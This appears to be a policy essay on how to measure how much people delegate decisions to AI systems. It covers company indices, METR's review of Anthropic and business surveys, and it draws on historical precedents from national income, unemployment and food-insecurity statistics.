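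The researchers also found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. But users choose whether to send feedback, and the kind of person who does may have changed. Users also rated the riskier conversations higher than average, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction could mistake this problem for a success.

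### Why a rising share can mislead

Almost all of these figures are shares of what one company sees, whereas people who worry about gradual disempowerment want to know about the whole economy. Suppose that businesses in a small economy make a million decisions a month. AI systems make 50,000 of them with no approval, and firms buy those systems from two vendors, A and B. Vendor A also handles 30,000 conversations in which people only ask for help. During the following year some firms switch vendors, moving 20,000 automated decisions from B to A, and nothing else changes. If each automated decision takes one conversation, the figures look like this:

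| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions at vendor A | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Conversations at A in which people ask for help | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Automated share of A's conversations | 25% | 50% |
| Automated decisions at vendor B | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Delegated share of all decisions in the economy | 5% | 5% |

Vendor A could truthfully report that its automated share had doubled, and a newspaper might conclude that AI was taking over decisions twice as fast. The newspaper could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If A's automated decisions had instead grown from 10,000 to 20,000 while B's stayed the same, and students and job seekers had brought A's other conversations to 180,000, A's automated share would have fallen to 10% even though delegation in the economy had risen to 6%.

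Anthropic tracks the longest Claude Code turns, those in the top 0.1%, as a sign of how much independence people allow the tool. These turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects the decline was partly because the number of users had doubled by mid-February, and newcomers use the tool differently. Existing users may have kept delegating as much as before.

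A measure of the whole economy needs a denominator from outside the vendor. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, provides one for code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of public commits (saved changes to code) there at 4.5%. This share would also rise if programmers switched to Claude from a rival, but researchers can add up the activity of all vendors' agents. Anthropic cites one such combined figure, reporting that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This figure doesn't show whether a person approved the code, and there is no comparable public record for work such as handling refunds and mortgages.

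### Who controls the company figures

Anthropic decides what to measure, and Claude does much of the classifying. The company can change its methods, withhold a result or end a series. It already changed how it samples conversations for the June edition, and outsiders who wanted a consistent series had no say in that decision. The change had good reasons, since people increasingly use Claude for long tasks that chat transcripts don't capture well.

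Anthropic has incentives to report both high and low figures for the share of research that Claude leads. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive has called for AI development to slow down. A high figure could impress investors and also strengthen the case for regulation. A low one might reassure people who fear losing control. Any bias in the figure is therefore hard to correct for, because its direction is unknown.

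Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It has published findings that make its product look bad, such as the finding in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave higher ratings to riskier conversations. It also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review its February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) judged that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

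METR then got much deeper access, interviewing Anthropic's researchers and seeing internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

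Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

This is a serious argument, and it would apply to almost any detailed account of how a leading AI company delegates its research. It applies much less to a count of refunds that customers' agents approve without review, because that count would hardly help anyone build a better model. Anthropic would have more trouble justifying keeping it secret, although its customers might object to its release.

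Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is largely true, which makes outside checks more important. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could verify the R&D Automation Index, but the public would benefit only if they could publish their findings. Anthropic has also urged other developers to release similar figures, according to Yeni Safak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. If a second company published an index, it would be harder for Anthropic to stop publishing its own without being noticed.

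### Three surveys of adoption

Surveys of firms and workers avoid some of these problems because their organisers can choose whom to ask. But their results differ widely even on AI adoption, which should be much easier to measure than delegation. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of these surveys at the end of 2025: the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey; the Real-Time Population Survey, which academics run; and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs with economists from Stanford and the Hoover Institution.

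| Survey | Who answers | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |

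These figures could all be right because they count different things. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have one worker each and one has 91. Only the large firm uses AI, and 40 of its staff use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms, with those of at least 250 employees making up under 1% of all firms but employing 56% of workers.

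Allen thinks these differences in what the surveys count explain most of the gap, but wording also contributes. When the Census Bureau broadened its adoption question, the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, from under 5% to about 12%. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory that uses a robot arm but no chatbot can count as an AI user.

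Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census survey respondents don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Employees know how they use AI themselves, including uses they haven't mentioned to their manager, but they may not know about a system that sets prices in another department.

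A survey of delegation would have the same problems. Suppose only the big firm in the example lets AI decide refunds. Then 10% of firms, employing 91% of workers, delegate refunds. If the big firm also handles 99% of all refunds, AI decides 99% of them. People who worry about gradual disempowerment would care most about the share of refunds that AI decides, and none of these three surveys is designed to produce anything like that figure.

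### Central banks as a middle option

Central banks are a middle option between statistical agencies and AI companies. They are public institutions with no AI product to sell, and some already survey business executives regularly, so they can add temporary questions and publish quickly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked Texas executives about AI and published the results in *Special Questions* (2026) on 26 May 2026, six days after the last answers arrived. The Census Bureau took about three months to do the same for its AI supplement.

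The Dallas Fed has also repeated its basic question about AI use. Among service firms, use rose from 41% in April 2024 to 69% in December 2025 and then stayed there. Among manufacturers, it rose from 28% to 57% by May 2026. The Atlanta Fed's survey is national and monthly, but it had included its AI questions only once by the time of Allen's note in April 2026.

Small samples are the main weakness. The Dallas Fed had 313 respondents, all in Texas, and the Atlanta Fed had 1,032. When the Dallas Fed asked firms with widespread AI use whether AI was part of their core operations, 63% said yes, but only 43 firms answered. Even if those firms were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. With samples this small, a central bank could detect a large change in delegation across the economy, but it would struggle to measure delegation at hospitals or small lenders.

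The Dallas Fed asked about use, jobs, productivity and wages, but not about who makes decisions. Some executives touched on this in their written comments. One, at a professional services firm, listed negotiation and human resources among the work that AI had replaced. A lender said that much of its AI came through suppliers and that its employees were only beginning to realise this, which suggests that some firms would unintentionally understate delegation. A restaurant business uses AI to predict how many of certain products should be ready every 15 minutes, but didn't say whether a manager approves the plan or the kitchen follows it without approval. The Dallas Fed could find out by adding one question.

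## National income and unemployment: private estimates made official in the 1930s and 1940s

An independent measure of AI delegation could be a first step towards an official one, as happened with national income, the total that people and firms earn from a year's production. Private researchers in the United States published estimates of national income for more than a decade before the government began a regular series. The lasting method for measuring unemployment, however, came from statisticians inside the government, after outsiders had complained for years about poor counts.

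### National income

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit, grew out of a dispute about inequality. Rockoff (2020), in *Off to a Good Start*, describes how Malcolm Rorty, a conservative business economist, invited the socialist Nahum Stone to lunch after reading Stone's criticism of another socialist's statistics. They wanted an organisation whose figures both sides would accept. The NBER received its charter in 1920 and in 1921 published its first study of national income, covering 1909 to 1919.

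Its researchers estimated the total twice. Willford King added up what buyers paid for final products, and Oswald Knauth added up what workers and owners received for producing them. Because somebody receives every dollar that buyers spend, the two totals should match, and they were close. This agreement gave sceptics a reason to believe the figure even if they distrusted the researchers. Anthropic's Economic Index has no equivalent check, because nobody else can count the same conversations by another method.

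King kept the series going through the 1920s, but confidence in it fell. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane 2012) reports that many people questioned his decision to count items such as the services families get from things they own. The NBER's leaders also had doubts and decided to replace him. A business research group, the National Industrial Conference Board, had its own series. The Federal Trade Commission published an official estimate in 1926, but Congress refused to fund the commission's research the following year, according to a history from the College of Coastal Georgia.

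This changed during the Depression, when the Senate passed Resolution 220 on 8 June 1932, telling the Department of Commerce to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. Its sponsor, Senator Robert La Follette, believed that more federal spending would help end the slump, and he needed better data to decide where the money should go (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020). According to *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013), nobody at the department knew how to construct such estimates, so it borrowed Simon Kuznets from the NBER, where he was working on national income. He joined the department in January 1933 (Neil, *Simon Kuznets*, 2020).

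The Senate received the report on 4 January 1934, 575 days after the resolution, compared with 500 days for the Census Bureau's latest AI questions. Kuznets arrived nearly seven months after the resolution, so he and a small team measured the whole economy in about a year. They also added figures for 1932, which the Senate hadn't requested. *National Income, 1929-32* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1934) states that Kuznets was "in full charge of the work".

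His team could move quickly because much of the data already existed. The tax authorities made special tabulations of companies' returns, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics supplied the farm estimates, and Ohio provided many unpublished figures. To fill some of the gaps, the team sent questionnaires to doctors, dentists, engineers and accountants. Robert Nathan, a former student of Kuznets who worked on the report, remembered "quickie surveys" and searching master's theses for numbers.

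The report showed that national income had fallen by more than half between 1929 and 1932. Much of this was due to falling prices, and the College of Coastal Georgia's history puts the price-adjusted fall at 30%. Fogel and colleagues report that its public sales exceeded those of the government's *Statistical Abstract*. Nathan returned in December 1934 to run a permanent national income section, and the department published estimates regularly from 1935, 14 years after the NBER's first study but only about three years after the Senate resolution.

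### Unemployment

The early unemployment figures were much worse. The 1920 census dropped its questions on the subject just as a recession began. At the worst point of that recession, estimates of the number of people out of work ranged from 3.5 million to 5.5 million, which is too wide a range to judge whether a relief programme is the right size. Card (2011), in *Origins of the Unemployment Rate*, traces how the modern definition then emerged.

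The 1930 census counted the unemployed, but its results were disputed. It found that 5% of "gainful workers" were out of work, able to work and looking for a job, and that another 1.6% had been laid off but weren't yet looking. Many politicians and other observers thought these figures were too low, and Congress authorised a recount in 21 cities in January 1931. In those cities the share who were out of work and looking had risen from 8.2% to 20.4% in about nine months, so the census figures could have been roughly right for April 1930 but were badly out of date by winter.

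Another problem was that the census defined gainful workers as people who usually worked for pay or profit, so a nineteen-year-old who had left school in 1930 and never found a job might not count as unemployed. The recount used the same questions, so it couldn't fix this.

The solution was almost a by-product of another project. In August 1937 Congress authorised a voluntary registration of the unemployed, using forms that postal workers would deliver. Census Bureau statisticians expected the results to be hard to interpret, since nobody would know who had failed to register, so they won approval and funding for a check on a random sample of postal routes. On those routes, postal workers would interview households in person.

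Interviewers asked whether each person had worked during the week of 14–20 November. If not, they asked whether the person wanted work, was able to work and was "actively seeking work". Anyone who answered yes to all three counted as unemployed, whether or not they had ever had a job. In January 1938 the Bureau reported that 20.2% of the labour force was unemployed, give or take 0.9 percentage points.

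Card describes how researchers at the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a federal relief agency, then turned the method into a monthly survey, which began in December 1939 in 64 counties. They kept the test of actively seeking work, but they also asked people who weren't looking why not. Those who believed no work was available still counted as unemployed, as did people who had stopped looking because of a temporary illness.

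Card gives the survey's first rate, for April 1940, as 8.8%, but Fogel and colleagues put unemployment above 14% until the end of that year. Some of this gap may come from how people on government relief projects were counted. In the 1937 check, that choice alone moved the rate from 16.4% to 20.2%.

The WPA's survey moved to the Census Bureau in 1942. Its critics included the economist Clarence Long, who complained that year that its measure of unemployment owed more to "statistical expediency" than to economic theory. He had a point, since economists developed a theory of job search only decades later. But the measure spread, and in 1947 an international conference of labour statisticians adopted a standard based on it. People who study AI delegation also lack an agreed theory, and these events suggest they could start counting without one.

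### Why one took longer

| | National income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimates | The NBER's study, 1921 | Rival estimates for the 1920–21 recession |
| Congress or the Senate orders figures | June 1932 | January 1931 and August 1937 |
| First official figures from the new method | January 1934 | January 1938 |
| Regular official series | 1935 | 1940 |
| Years from early estimates to regular series | 14 | About 19 |

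The 19-year lag for unemployment is a rough guide because the rival estimates were hardly credible and no private series was ready for the government to adopt. The lag was about nine years if measured from the 1931 recount. The monthly survey began only two years after the 1937 check.

National income estimates became official quickly because there was a crisis, an order from the Senate and a method that academics had already developed. Before the crisis, more than ten years of published estimates had not produced an official series, and the Federal Trade Commission's attempt had ended after one report. For unemployment, the government had the crisis and the order by January 1931 but no good method, so it repeated the questions that people were already criticising. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a tested method is worth having before anyone in power asks for it, especially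 since academics can't arrange the crisis or the order.

For AI delegation, the crisis is the most worrying of the three conditions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could look like success at first, so there may never be a crisis like the crash of 1929 to push a legislature to act. Even the crash led to figures only in January 1934, four years into the Depression, when the report could help the government plan a recovery but not prevent the collapse.

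### What Kuznets gave up

Kuznets decided how the 1934 report defined national income, and the report cautioned that readers could "scarcely" infer a nation's welfare from it. In October 1936, President Roosevelt used the figures in a campaign speech in Pittsburgh, saying that national income had fallen from $81 billion to $38 billion before he took office and would pass $60 billion that year. He did not adjust the figures for prices. The speech made the statistic more prominent, but the public was also learning to judge the government by it.

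Kuznets had returned to the NBER by then, and the war gave his successors at the Commerce Department a reason to redesign the measure. In 1941, national income was $94 billion and defence spending was $13 billion, which left $81 billion for everything else. For 1943, officials expected national income of $110 billion, and the White House proposed $56 billion of defence spending. That would leave $54 billion, so Americans would apparently have to cut everything else by a third.

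Milton Gilbert, who ran the department's estimates, thought this comparison was wrong. The government's bill for tanks included business taxes and the wear on factories, while national income excluded both. He replaced national income with gross national product (GNP), which included them, and broke GNP down by who did the spending. His figures implied that only about 10% of the war output planned for 1943 would have to come out of everyday consumer goods and services and the government's civilian spending. Nearly half would come from private investment and durable goods such as cars, and the rest from extra production.

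Gilbert defined final product by who bought it, counting anything that a person or a government bought, as well as businesses' purchases of buildings and equipment. Kuznets wanted to count what benefited people. He objected that some government work serves businesses and is therefore a cost of production. In principle he also wanted to leave out "regrettable necessities", such as the cost of commuting, which people pay only because of how they earn a living.

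They disagreed most sharply about the military. Kuznets accepted that weapons should count during a major war but thought that most military spending should be excluded in peacetime, since an army protects what people consume without adding to it. He calculated the nation's net product both ways, and Rockoff gives the results:

| Kuznets's definition | Change, 1939–41 | Change, 1941–43 |
|---|---|---|
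| Peacetime: leaves out most military spending | Up 20–21% | Down 7–8% |
| Wartime: counts goods for war | Up 24–28% | Up 16–36% |

Between 1941 and 1943, the same economy either shrank or grew fast, depending on the definition.

After the war the department kept military spending in the national accounts. In 1948 Kuznets attacked the new accounts in print, and Gilbert and three colleagues replied that his approach was impractical. They had a strong case, because statisticians can easily agree on who bought a train ticket but may never agree on whether the journey was a regrettable necessity. Kuznets would reply that an easy measure of the wrong thing can mislead people for decades. He lost the argument, and one of the four, George Jaszi, later counted helping to bring Kuznets's definition "down to earth" among his main achievements.

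Kuznets's work did become permanent. Sutch, in *National Income and Product Accounts*, notes that the same office and its successor have kept the accounts since 1947. From 1958, the department also took up some of his concerns by publishing more detail on what government spending was for. But outsiders now depended on officials even to learn how the figures were calculated. Carson (2020), in *Some Inflection Points in BEA's Pursuit of Its Mission*, recounts that Jaszi, by then the office's director, apologised in the early 1970s for publishing too little about its methods. The office took almost 15 more years to fix this.

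The official unemployment rate also left out part of what the people who shaped it wanted to measure. In the 1920s, a committee of the American Statistical Association wanted the census to count people who worked part-time but wanted more hours. The 1930 census left them out, and Mary van Kleeck, who chaired the committee, complained publicly. In the 1937 check, they made up another 10.2% of the labour force, but the Census Bureau reported them separately from the main rate. The monthly survey had no permanent question about them until 1955.

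In July 1945, the Census Bureau dropped the WPA's question about why people weren't looking for work. A machinist who had stopped looking because every plant in town had closed would have been counted as unemployed in June and outside the labour force in July. The Bureau had doubts about the answers' reliability, so its decision was reasonable, but it removed some of the people hit hardest from the unemployment count.

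A statistical agency that adopted a measure of AI delegation would probably make similar changes. Rubber-stamping would be an obvious thing to drop, because it is so hard to count. Agencies can also rename a contested concept, as the Department of Agriculture later did with hunger. They also design figures for their users, as Gilbert did for war planners. For AI, that would probably mean figures on jobs and investment.

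Academics could protect themselves by continuing to publish their own version. Other economists kept using Kuznets's estimates for decades and adapted them to their own purposes. John Kendrick, for example, based his study of productivity on them but added military spending back.

### Decisions without ledgers

Kuznets had an advantage that nobody measuring AI delegation will have. Employers already kept payrolls and accounts, and since 1913 the income tax had given companies a legal reason to report their profits. No law requires an online shop to report how many refunds its AI system decided without review. The shop's software probably logs each refund, perhaps more thoroughly than a clerk would have, but other shops will log theirs differently, so the records will be hard to add up.

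Unpaid housework may be a better comparison for delegation than wages. The NBER's first study valued women's unpaid work at home at slightly less than a third of measured national income. Kuznets put it at $23 billion for 1929, more than a quarter. The estimators knew it was large but left it out of the total. Kuznets thought work at home was too different from work for the market, though Kane also stresses the lack of adequate data. Official statisticians could likewise agree that delegation matters but leave it out of the figures people watch.

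Unemployment is a more hopeful precedent. Payrolls show who has a job, but no ledger lists the people who want one and can't find it. The WPA's researchers dealt with this by asking people whether they had looked for work. John Webb, one of them, argued in 1939 that looking for work is an activity, so people can report it as easily as working. A survey of delegation could similarly ask whether, last week, anyone at the firm looked at individual refund requests before the AI system paid or refused them.

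Finding the right respondent would be harder for a survey of AI delegation than for an unemployment survey. People know whether they looked for work last week, but a question about loan decisions would have to reach a bank's lending department. Academics could try such a survey on a few hundred firms without waiting for a crisis or an order from Congress.

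## Food insecurity: an advocates' survey made official in 1995

For 28 years the U.S. government published official figures on whether families skipped meals because they couldn't afford food, using questions that university researchers and anti-hunger campaigners had helped to develop. In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that it would stop producing the figures. The case resembles AI delegation because people disagreed about the concept, existing records didn't capture it, and many of those who wanted it measured were campaigning for a cause.

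### From kitchen interviews to a national survey

In 1984 a presidential task force on food assistance regretted that it couldn't say how much hunger there was, because no official count existed. Unofficial estimates varied widely. *The Food Security Measure*, a later review by the National Academies, quotes the task force's complaint that "unsubstantiated assertions" were taking the place of hard information.

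Campaigners and academics were already working on better questions. The Food Research and Action Center, an anti-hunger group, created the Community Childhood Hunger Identification Project, which surveyed families in the 1980s. For *Understanding hunger and developing indicators to assess it in women and children* (1992), Radimer, Olson and colleagues at Cornell University first interviewed 32 women in upstate New York who had experienced hunger. The women talked about the quality of their food and their state of mind as well as how much they ate, and they described hunger as something they managed. The researchers turned these accounts into a questionnaire, tried it on 189 women and produced separate scales for households, women and children. *Validation of the Radimer/Cornell measures of hunger and food insecurity* (1995) reports a further test of the questions in 1993, on a random sample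 of 193 households in a rural county.

These samples were far too small and local to give a national rate, but they showed that people could answer the questions. They also cost much less than a national survey. A university team could start studying AI delegation the same way, by asking thirty loan officers and refund clerks how decisions were handed over to AI systems where they work.

The legal mandate came from the National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990, which required a ten-year plan for assessing Americans' diets. The plan called for officials to recommend a standard way to measure "food insecurity". An expert panel had just defined the term as limited or uncertain access to adequate, safe food, or a limited ability to get food in socially acceptable ways.

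USDA staff began reviewing the research in 1992, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. In January 1994, a conference of officials, academics and private researchers agreed on the concept and on a working form of the survey. The Census Bureau then tested the questions. In April 1995, it added them as a supplement to the monthly Current Population Survey and conducted about 45,000 interviews.

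The analysis took much longer than the fieldwork. USDA hired a research company, Abt Associates, whose team included Christine Olson, one of the Cornell researchers, and Cheryl Wehler, who had worked on the childhood hunger project. *Household Food Security in the United States in 1995* (Hamilton, Cook and colleagues, 1997) describes how this team built the official scale. The first national results came out in September 1997, 44 months after the conference. That is well over twice as long as the Census Bureau needed for its latest AI questions.

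The Food Research and Action Center (FRAC, 2026) claims that its project prompted USDA and the Census Bureau to ask about food security. FRAC has an interest in taking the credit, and the 1990 law and the Cornell research mattered too. But because Wehler was on the team, it is hard to dispute that the project influenced the official measure.

### How eighteen questions become one scale

Households with children answer up to 18 questions, and other households answer up to ten. The questions cover experiences ranging from worrying that food will run out to going a whole day without eating. They specify a lack of money or other resources as the reason, so dieting and fasting don't count.

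USDA combines the answers with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing. An exam has easy and hard questions, and a good student can usually answer both. Here the "hard" questions describe severe conditions, and a household in serious trouble will usually say yes to the milder ones as well. If θ is the severity of a household's food insecurity and b is the severity of the condition in the question, the model gives the chance of a yes as:

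P(yes) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The chance is 50% when θ equals b, 88% when θ is two units above b, and 12% when it is two units below.

Statisticians estimate how severe each condition is from the pattern of answers, since fewer people report the worse ones. Hamilton and colleagues give figures for 994 households with children, excluding better-off households that had shown no sign of difficulty. In 60% of the 994 households, the respondent had worried about food running out. Adults had cut or skipped meals in 24%, the respondent had gone hungry in 12%, and a child had gone a whole day without food in 0.4%.

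The model assumes that every question is equally good at separating households. This means that only the number of yeses matters, as long as households answer the same set of questions. Here is how a couple without children might score for the past twelve months:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Did you worry that food would run out before you had money for more? | Sometimes | 1 |
| Did food run out when you had no money for more? | Sometimes | 1 |
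| Were you unable to afford balanced meals? | Often | 1 |
| Did adults cut or skip meals because of money? | Yes | 1 |
| Did that happen in at least three months? | Yes | 1 |
| Did you eat less than you felt you should? | Yes | 1 |
| Were you hungry but didn't eat? | No | 0 |
| Did you lose weight? | No | 0 |
| Did adults go a whole day without eating? | No | 0 |
| Did that happen in at least three months? | – | 0 |
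| **Total** | | **6** |

A household without children is food insecure if it scores at least three, and is in the most severe category if it scores at least six. For households with children, which can score up to 18, the thresholds are three and eight. The couple is therefore in the most severe category. If they had cut meals in only two months, they would have scored five and been in the milder category.

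A simple count loses some information because "often" and "sometimes" both score one point, so a family that runs out of food every week can score the same as one that ran out twice. The team also tested questions about food banks and soup kitchens. Using these falls under the broad definition of food insecurity, which mentions socially acceptable ways of getting food, but the questions fitted the scale poorly, so the team left them out.

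AI delegation might not fit a single scale. The Rasch model would work if firms that let AI dismiss staff nearly always let it approve refunds too. If many firms let it dismiss staff but not approve refunds, adding up their answers would hide the difference. Academics could check this by surveying a few hundred firms before asking an agency to adopt a scale.

### Why USDA stopped saying "hunger"

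Until 2006, USDA would have described the couple as "food insecure with hunger", even though the respondent said they had not gone hungry. This was one of the main criticisms of the measure. USDA asked the National Academies to review it, and a panel of ten experts reported in the National Research Council's *Food Insecurity and Hunger in the United States* (2006).

The panel wanted the survey to continue and supported its general method, but it objected to the label "hunger". Individuals feel hunger, whereas the survey classifies households and relies on one person to answer for everyone. A mother might go hungry so that her children could eat, and a count of people in "hungry" households would include the children. The panel recommended new labels and a separate programme to measure hunger in individuals.

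USDA changed the labels that year. "Food insecurity without hunger" became "low food security", and "food insecurity with hunger" became "very low food security". The questions and the scoring stayed the same, so figures from before and after the change are comparable. The share of households in the most severe category was 3.5% in 2003 and 5.4% in 2024.

The label "very low food security" matched the statisticians' data, but it needs an explanation. Campaigners lost "hunger", a word that everyone understands and that would make a good headline, such as "Seven million households went hungry". The National Academies' earlier review notes that some of the measure's developers had wanted it to cover hunger because they thought a hunger figure would be important for advocacy.

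But the old word, "hunger," also made the figures easier to attack. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *What the Latest Numbers on Hunger and Food Insecurity Really Say* stressed that someone who had to buy cheaper or less balanced food wasn't hungry by USDA's own definition. The panel was right about the label, since the survey had never measured how many people were hungry. Campaigners still lost out. The Economic Research Service's history of the measure describes later work on the household scale but mentions no separate survey of individual hunger.

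### The cancellation

USDA (2025) announced on 20 September 2025 that it would end the reports, calling them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It said the Clinton administration had created the study to support expanding SNAP, the programme formerly known as food stamps. It also argued that food insecurity had hardly changed while SNAP spending rose by more than 87% between 2019 and 2023.

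Some of these reasons are weak. The first survey took place under President Clinton, but the law behind it dates from 1990 and USDA staff started work in 1992, before he took office. In *'Easy to say it doesn't exist'* (Paul, 2026), Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, said she understood the survey to cost roughly $1.3 million a year. That is small for a survey the government used to judge programmes costing billions.

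The claim that the survey is redundant is stronger, because several other federal surveys have used the same questions. A USDA spokesperson made a similar point to Douglas (2026), in *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*. But Waxman also understood that USDA had withdrawn its funding for the food questions in other important surveys, including the National Health Interview Survey. If so, USDA was calling its survey redundant while withdrawing funding for some of the alternatives.

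The argument about SNAP spending would fail even if the rate had stayed flat. Prices, wages and unemployment also affect whether people can buy food, so extra spending might have prevented a rise. The 2006 panel had warned USDA against judging its food programmes by the national rate for this reason. Douglas reports that the rate had in fact risen for several years and that in 2024 it was the highest in a decade.

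Whether the survey was politicised is harder to settle. Campaigners had helped to create it and regularly used the results to argue for more food aid, though that does not make the results inaccurate. The 18 questions also stayed the same under presidents of both parties, and independent experts had supported the general method.

The timing gave critics reason to suspect other motives. In July 2025 President Trump had signed a law that cut SNAP and expanded its work requirements, and a year later 4.7 million people had lost their benefits. The survey would have been the best way to see what happened to them.

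According to CSPI (2026), an advocacy group for nutrition and health, USDA ended the survey by discontinuing its annual agreement with the Census Bureau, which had collected the data. The last report, published on 31 December 2025, put food insecurity at 13.7% of households in 2024, compared with 13.5% in 2023. KBIA's *Hunger rose slightly in the U.S., a new report shows* (2026) reports that about 48 million people lived in those households in 2024. USDA used to publish a new report every September, according to *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026) from Bread for the World, a Christian anti-hunger group, but USDA published none in September 2026.

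### What has replaced it

The Urban Institute has run a national survey on living costs since 2017, and in March 2026 it reported that food insecurity had remained high in 2025. USDA probably wouldn't have published its 2025 figure until September. But the institute doesn't regard its survey as a replacement for USDA's, and Waxman says reliable estimates for each state would be very difficult and expensive to produce. Matthew Rabbitt, who led the last three USDA reports, told Douglas that nobody is now monitoring food insecurity among American children, because the remaining surveys don't collect comparable information about them.

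Maine passed a law in March 2026 requiring its own annual survey and expects a first report by early 2027. The state can then track its own trend but won't have a current national average to compare it with.

Politicians have also started to produce their own figures. In a letter to the Agriculture Secretary that October, Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, presented a "food misery index" that combines higher grocery prices with falling SNAP participation. She put the cost to Americans at more than $22 billion since July 2025. The index estimates money lost rather than how many families can't afford enough food, and her opponents have little reason to trust it. The 1984 task force complained about arguments over figures like this.

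Senators Ben Ray Luján and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced the Food Assurance and Security Act in June 2026 to bring back the survey and the annual reports, according to *Luján, Blunt Rochester Introduce Bill To Restore USDA Food Security Supplemental Survey* (Clark, 2026). Both are Democrats, and their party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill. Even if it passed early in 2027, the first new survey would probably take place that December. The questions cover the previous twelve months, so there would be no comparable figures for 2025 or 2026, when the SNAP cuts began.

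### One department's support

Unlike national income, food insecurity became an official statistic without a crisis. The law gave officials a reason to act, and campaigners and academics had already tested questions that officials could use. USDA also had its own use for the number. Its Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the food programmes, reported the trend in "food insecurity with hunger" as a performance measure under a 1993 law, despite the problems that the panel later identified.

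This is encouraging for anyone who wants official figures on AI delegation and can't count on a crisis to prompt them. It also suggests looking beyond the Census Bureau for support. A banking regulator, for example, may need to know whether a person approves each loan to do its job, which would give it a reason to pay for a survey question about it.

Relying on one department is risky, though. USDA paid for the food survey and also ran the programmes that people judged by its results. The 1990 law had led to a standard measure, but the plan's task was only to recommend one, not to publish results every year. FRAC began working with members of Congress on a bill to require the report only after USDA had decided to end it.

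The questions themselves have survived because USDA published them with the scoring method, and anyone can use them. If an agency adopted questions on delegation, academics could keep asking the same ones in a smaller, separately funded survey. That survey would provide less detail than the agency's, but it could keep tracking the national trend if the agency stopped.

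## Management practices, gig work and working from home: academic surveys that came first

Academics also measured three more recent subjects before American statistical agencies did: how managers run their firms, how many people work outside ordinary jobs, and how much work people do from home. The official figures followed much sooner than they had for national income in the 1930s, but they didn't always agree with the academic ones. One early academic estimate probably overstated a change in the job market several times over.

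### Management practices

In 2004 the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen organised telephone interviews with managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked open questions, such as how the factory set targets and what happened to people who performed badly, and used the answers to score 18 management practices from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know they were being scored. The interviewers hadn't seen the firms' financial results, so they had little reason to give profitable firms higher scores. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive.

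The Census Bureau asked about the same subject six years later, in its Management and Organizational Practices Survey for 2010. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, a Bureau working paper, explains that the Bureau ran the survey in partnership with outside researchers, who then helped to expand it for 2015. Bloom and Van Reenen were among those researchers, so the people behind the independent measure helped to write the official one, as had happened with food insecurity. The National Science Foundation and private foundations helped to fund the academics' research.

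The official form uses multiple-choice questions instead of interviews, so nobody can compare its scores directly with those from 2004. But the link with productivity held up in the official data, where Bloom and his co-authors found that management practices accounted for more than a fifth of the differences in productivity between factories. The confirmation would be stronger if people with no stake in the original scores had designed the questions.

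The survey's questions about who makes decisions are the most useful for AI delegation. In its case for the 2021 round, the Census Bureau lists "the prevalence of decentralized decision rights" among the things it wants to measure. Respondents report whether the factory or its headquarters decides on hiring, pay rises and prices, and how much the factory can spend on equipment without headquarters' authorisation. Asking how much an AI system can spend on equipment without a person's authorisation would come close to measuring the unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to track. That question might be harder to answer, though. A plant manager knows the spending limit because headquarters set one, but many firms may never have set one for their AI.

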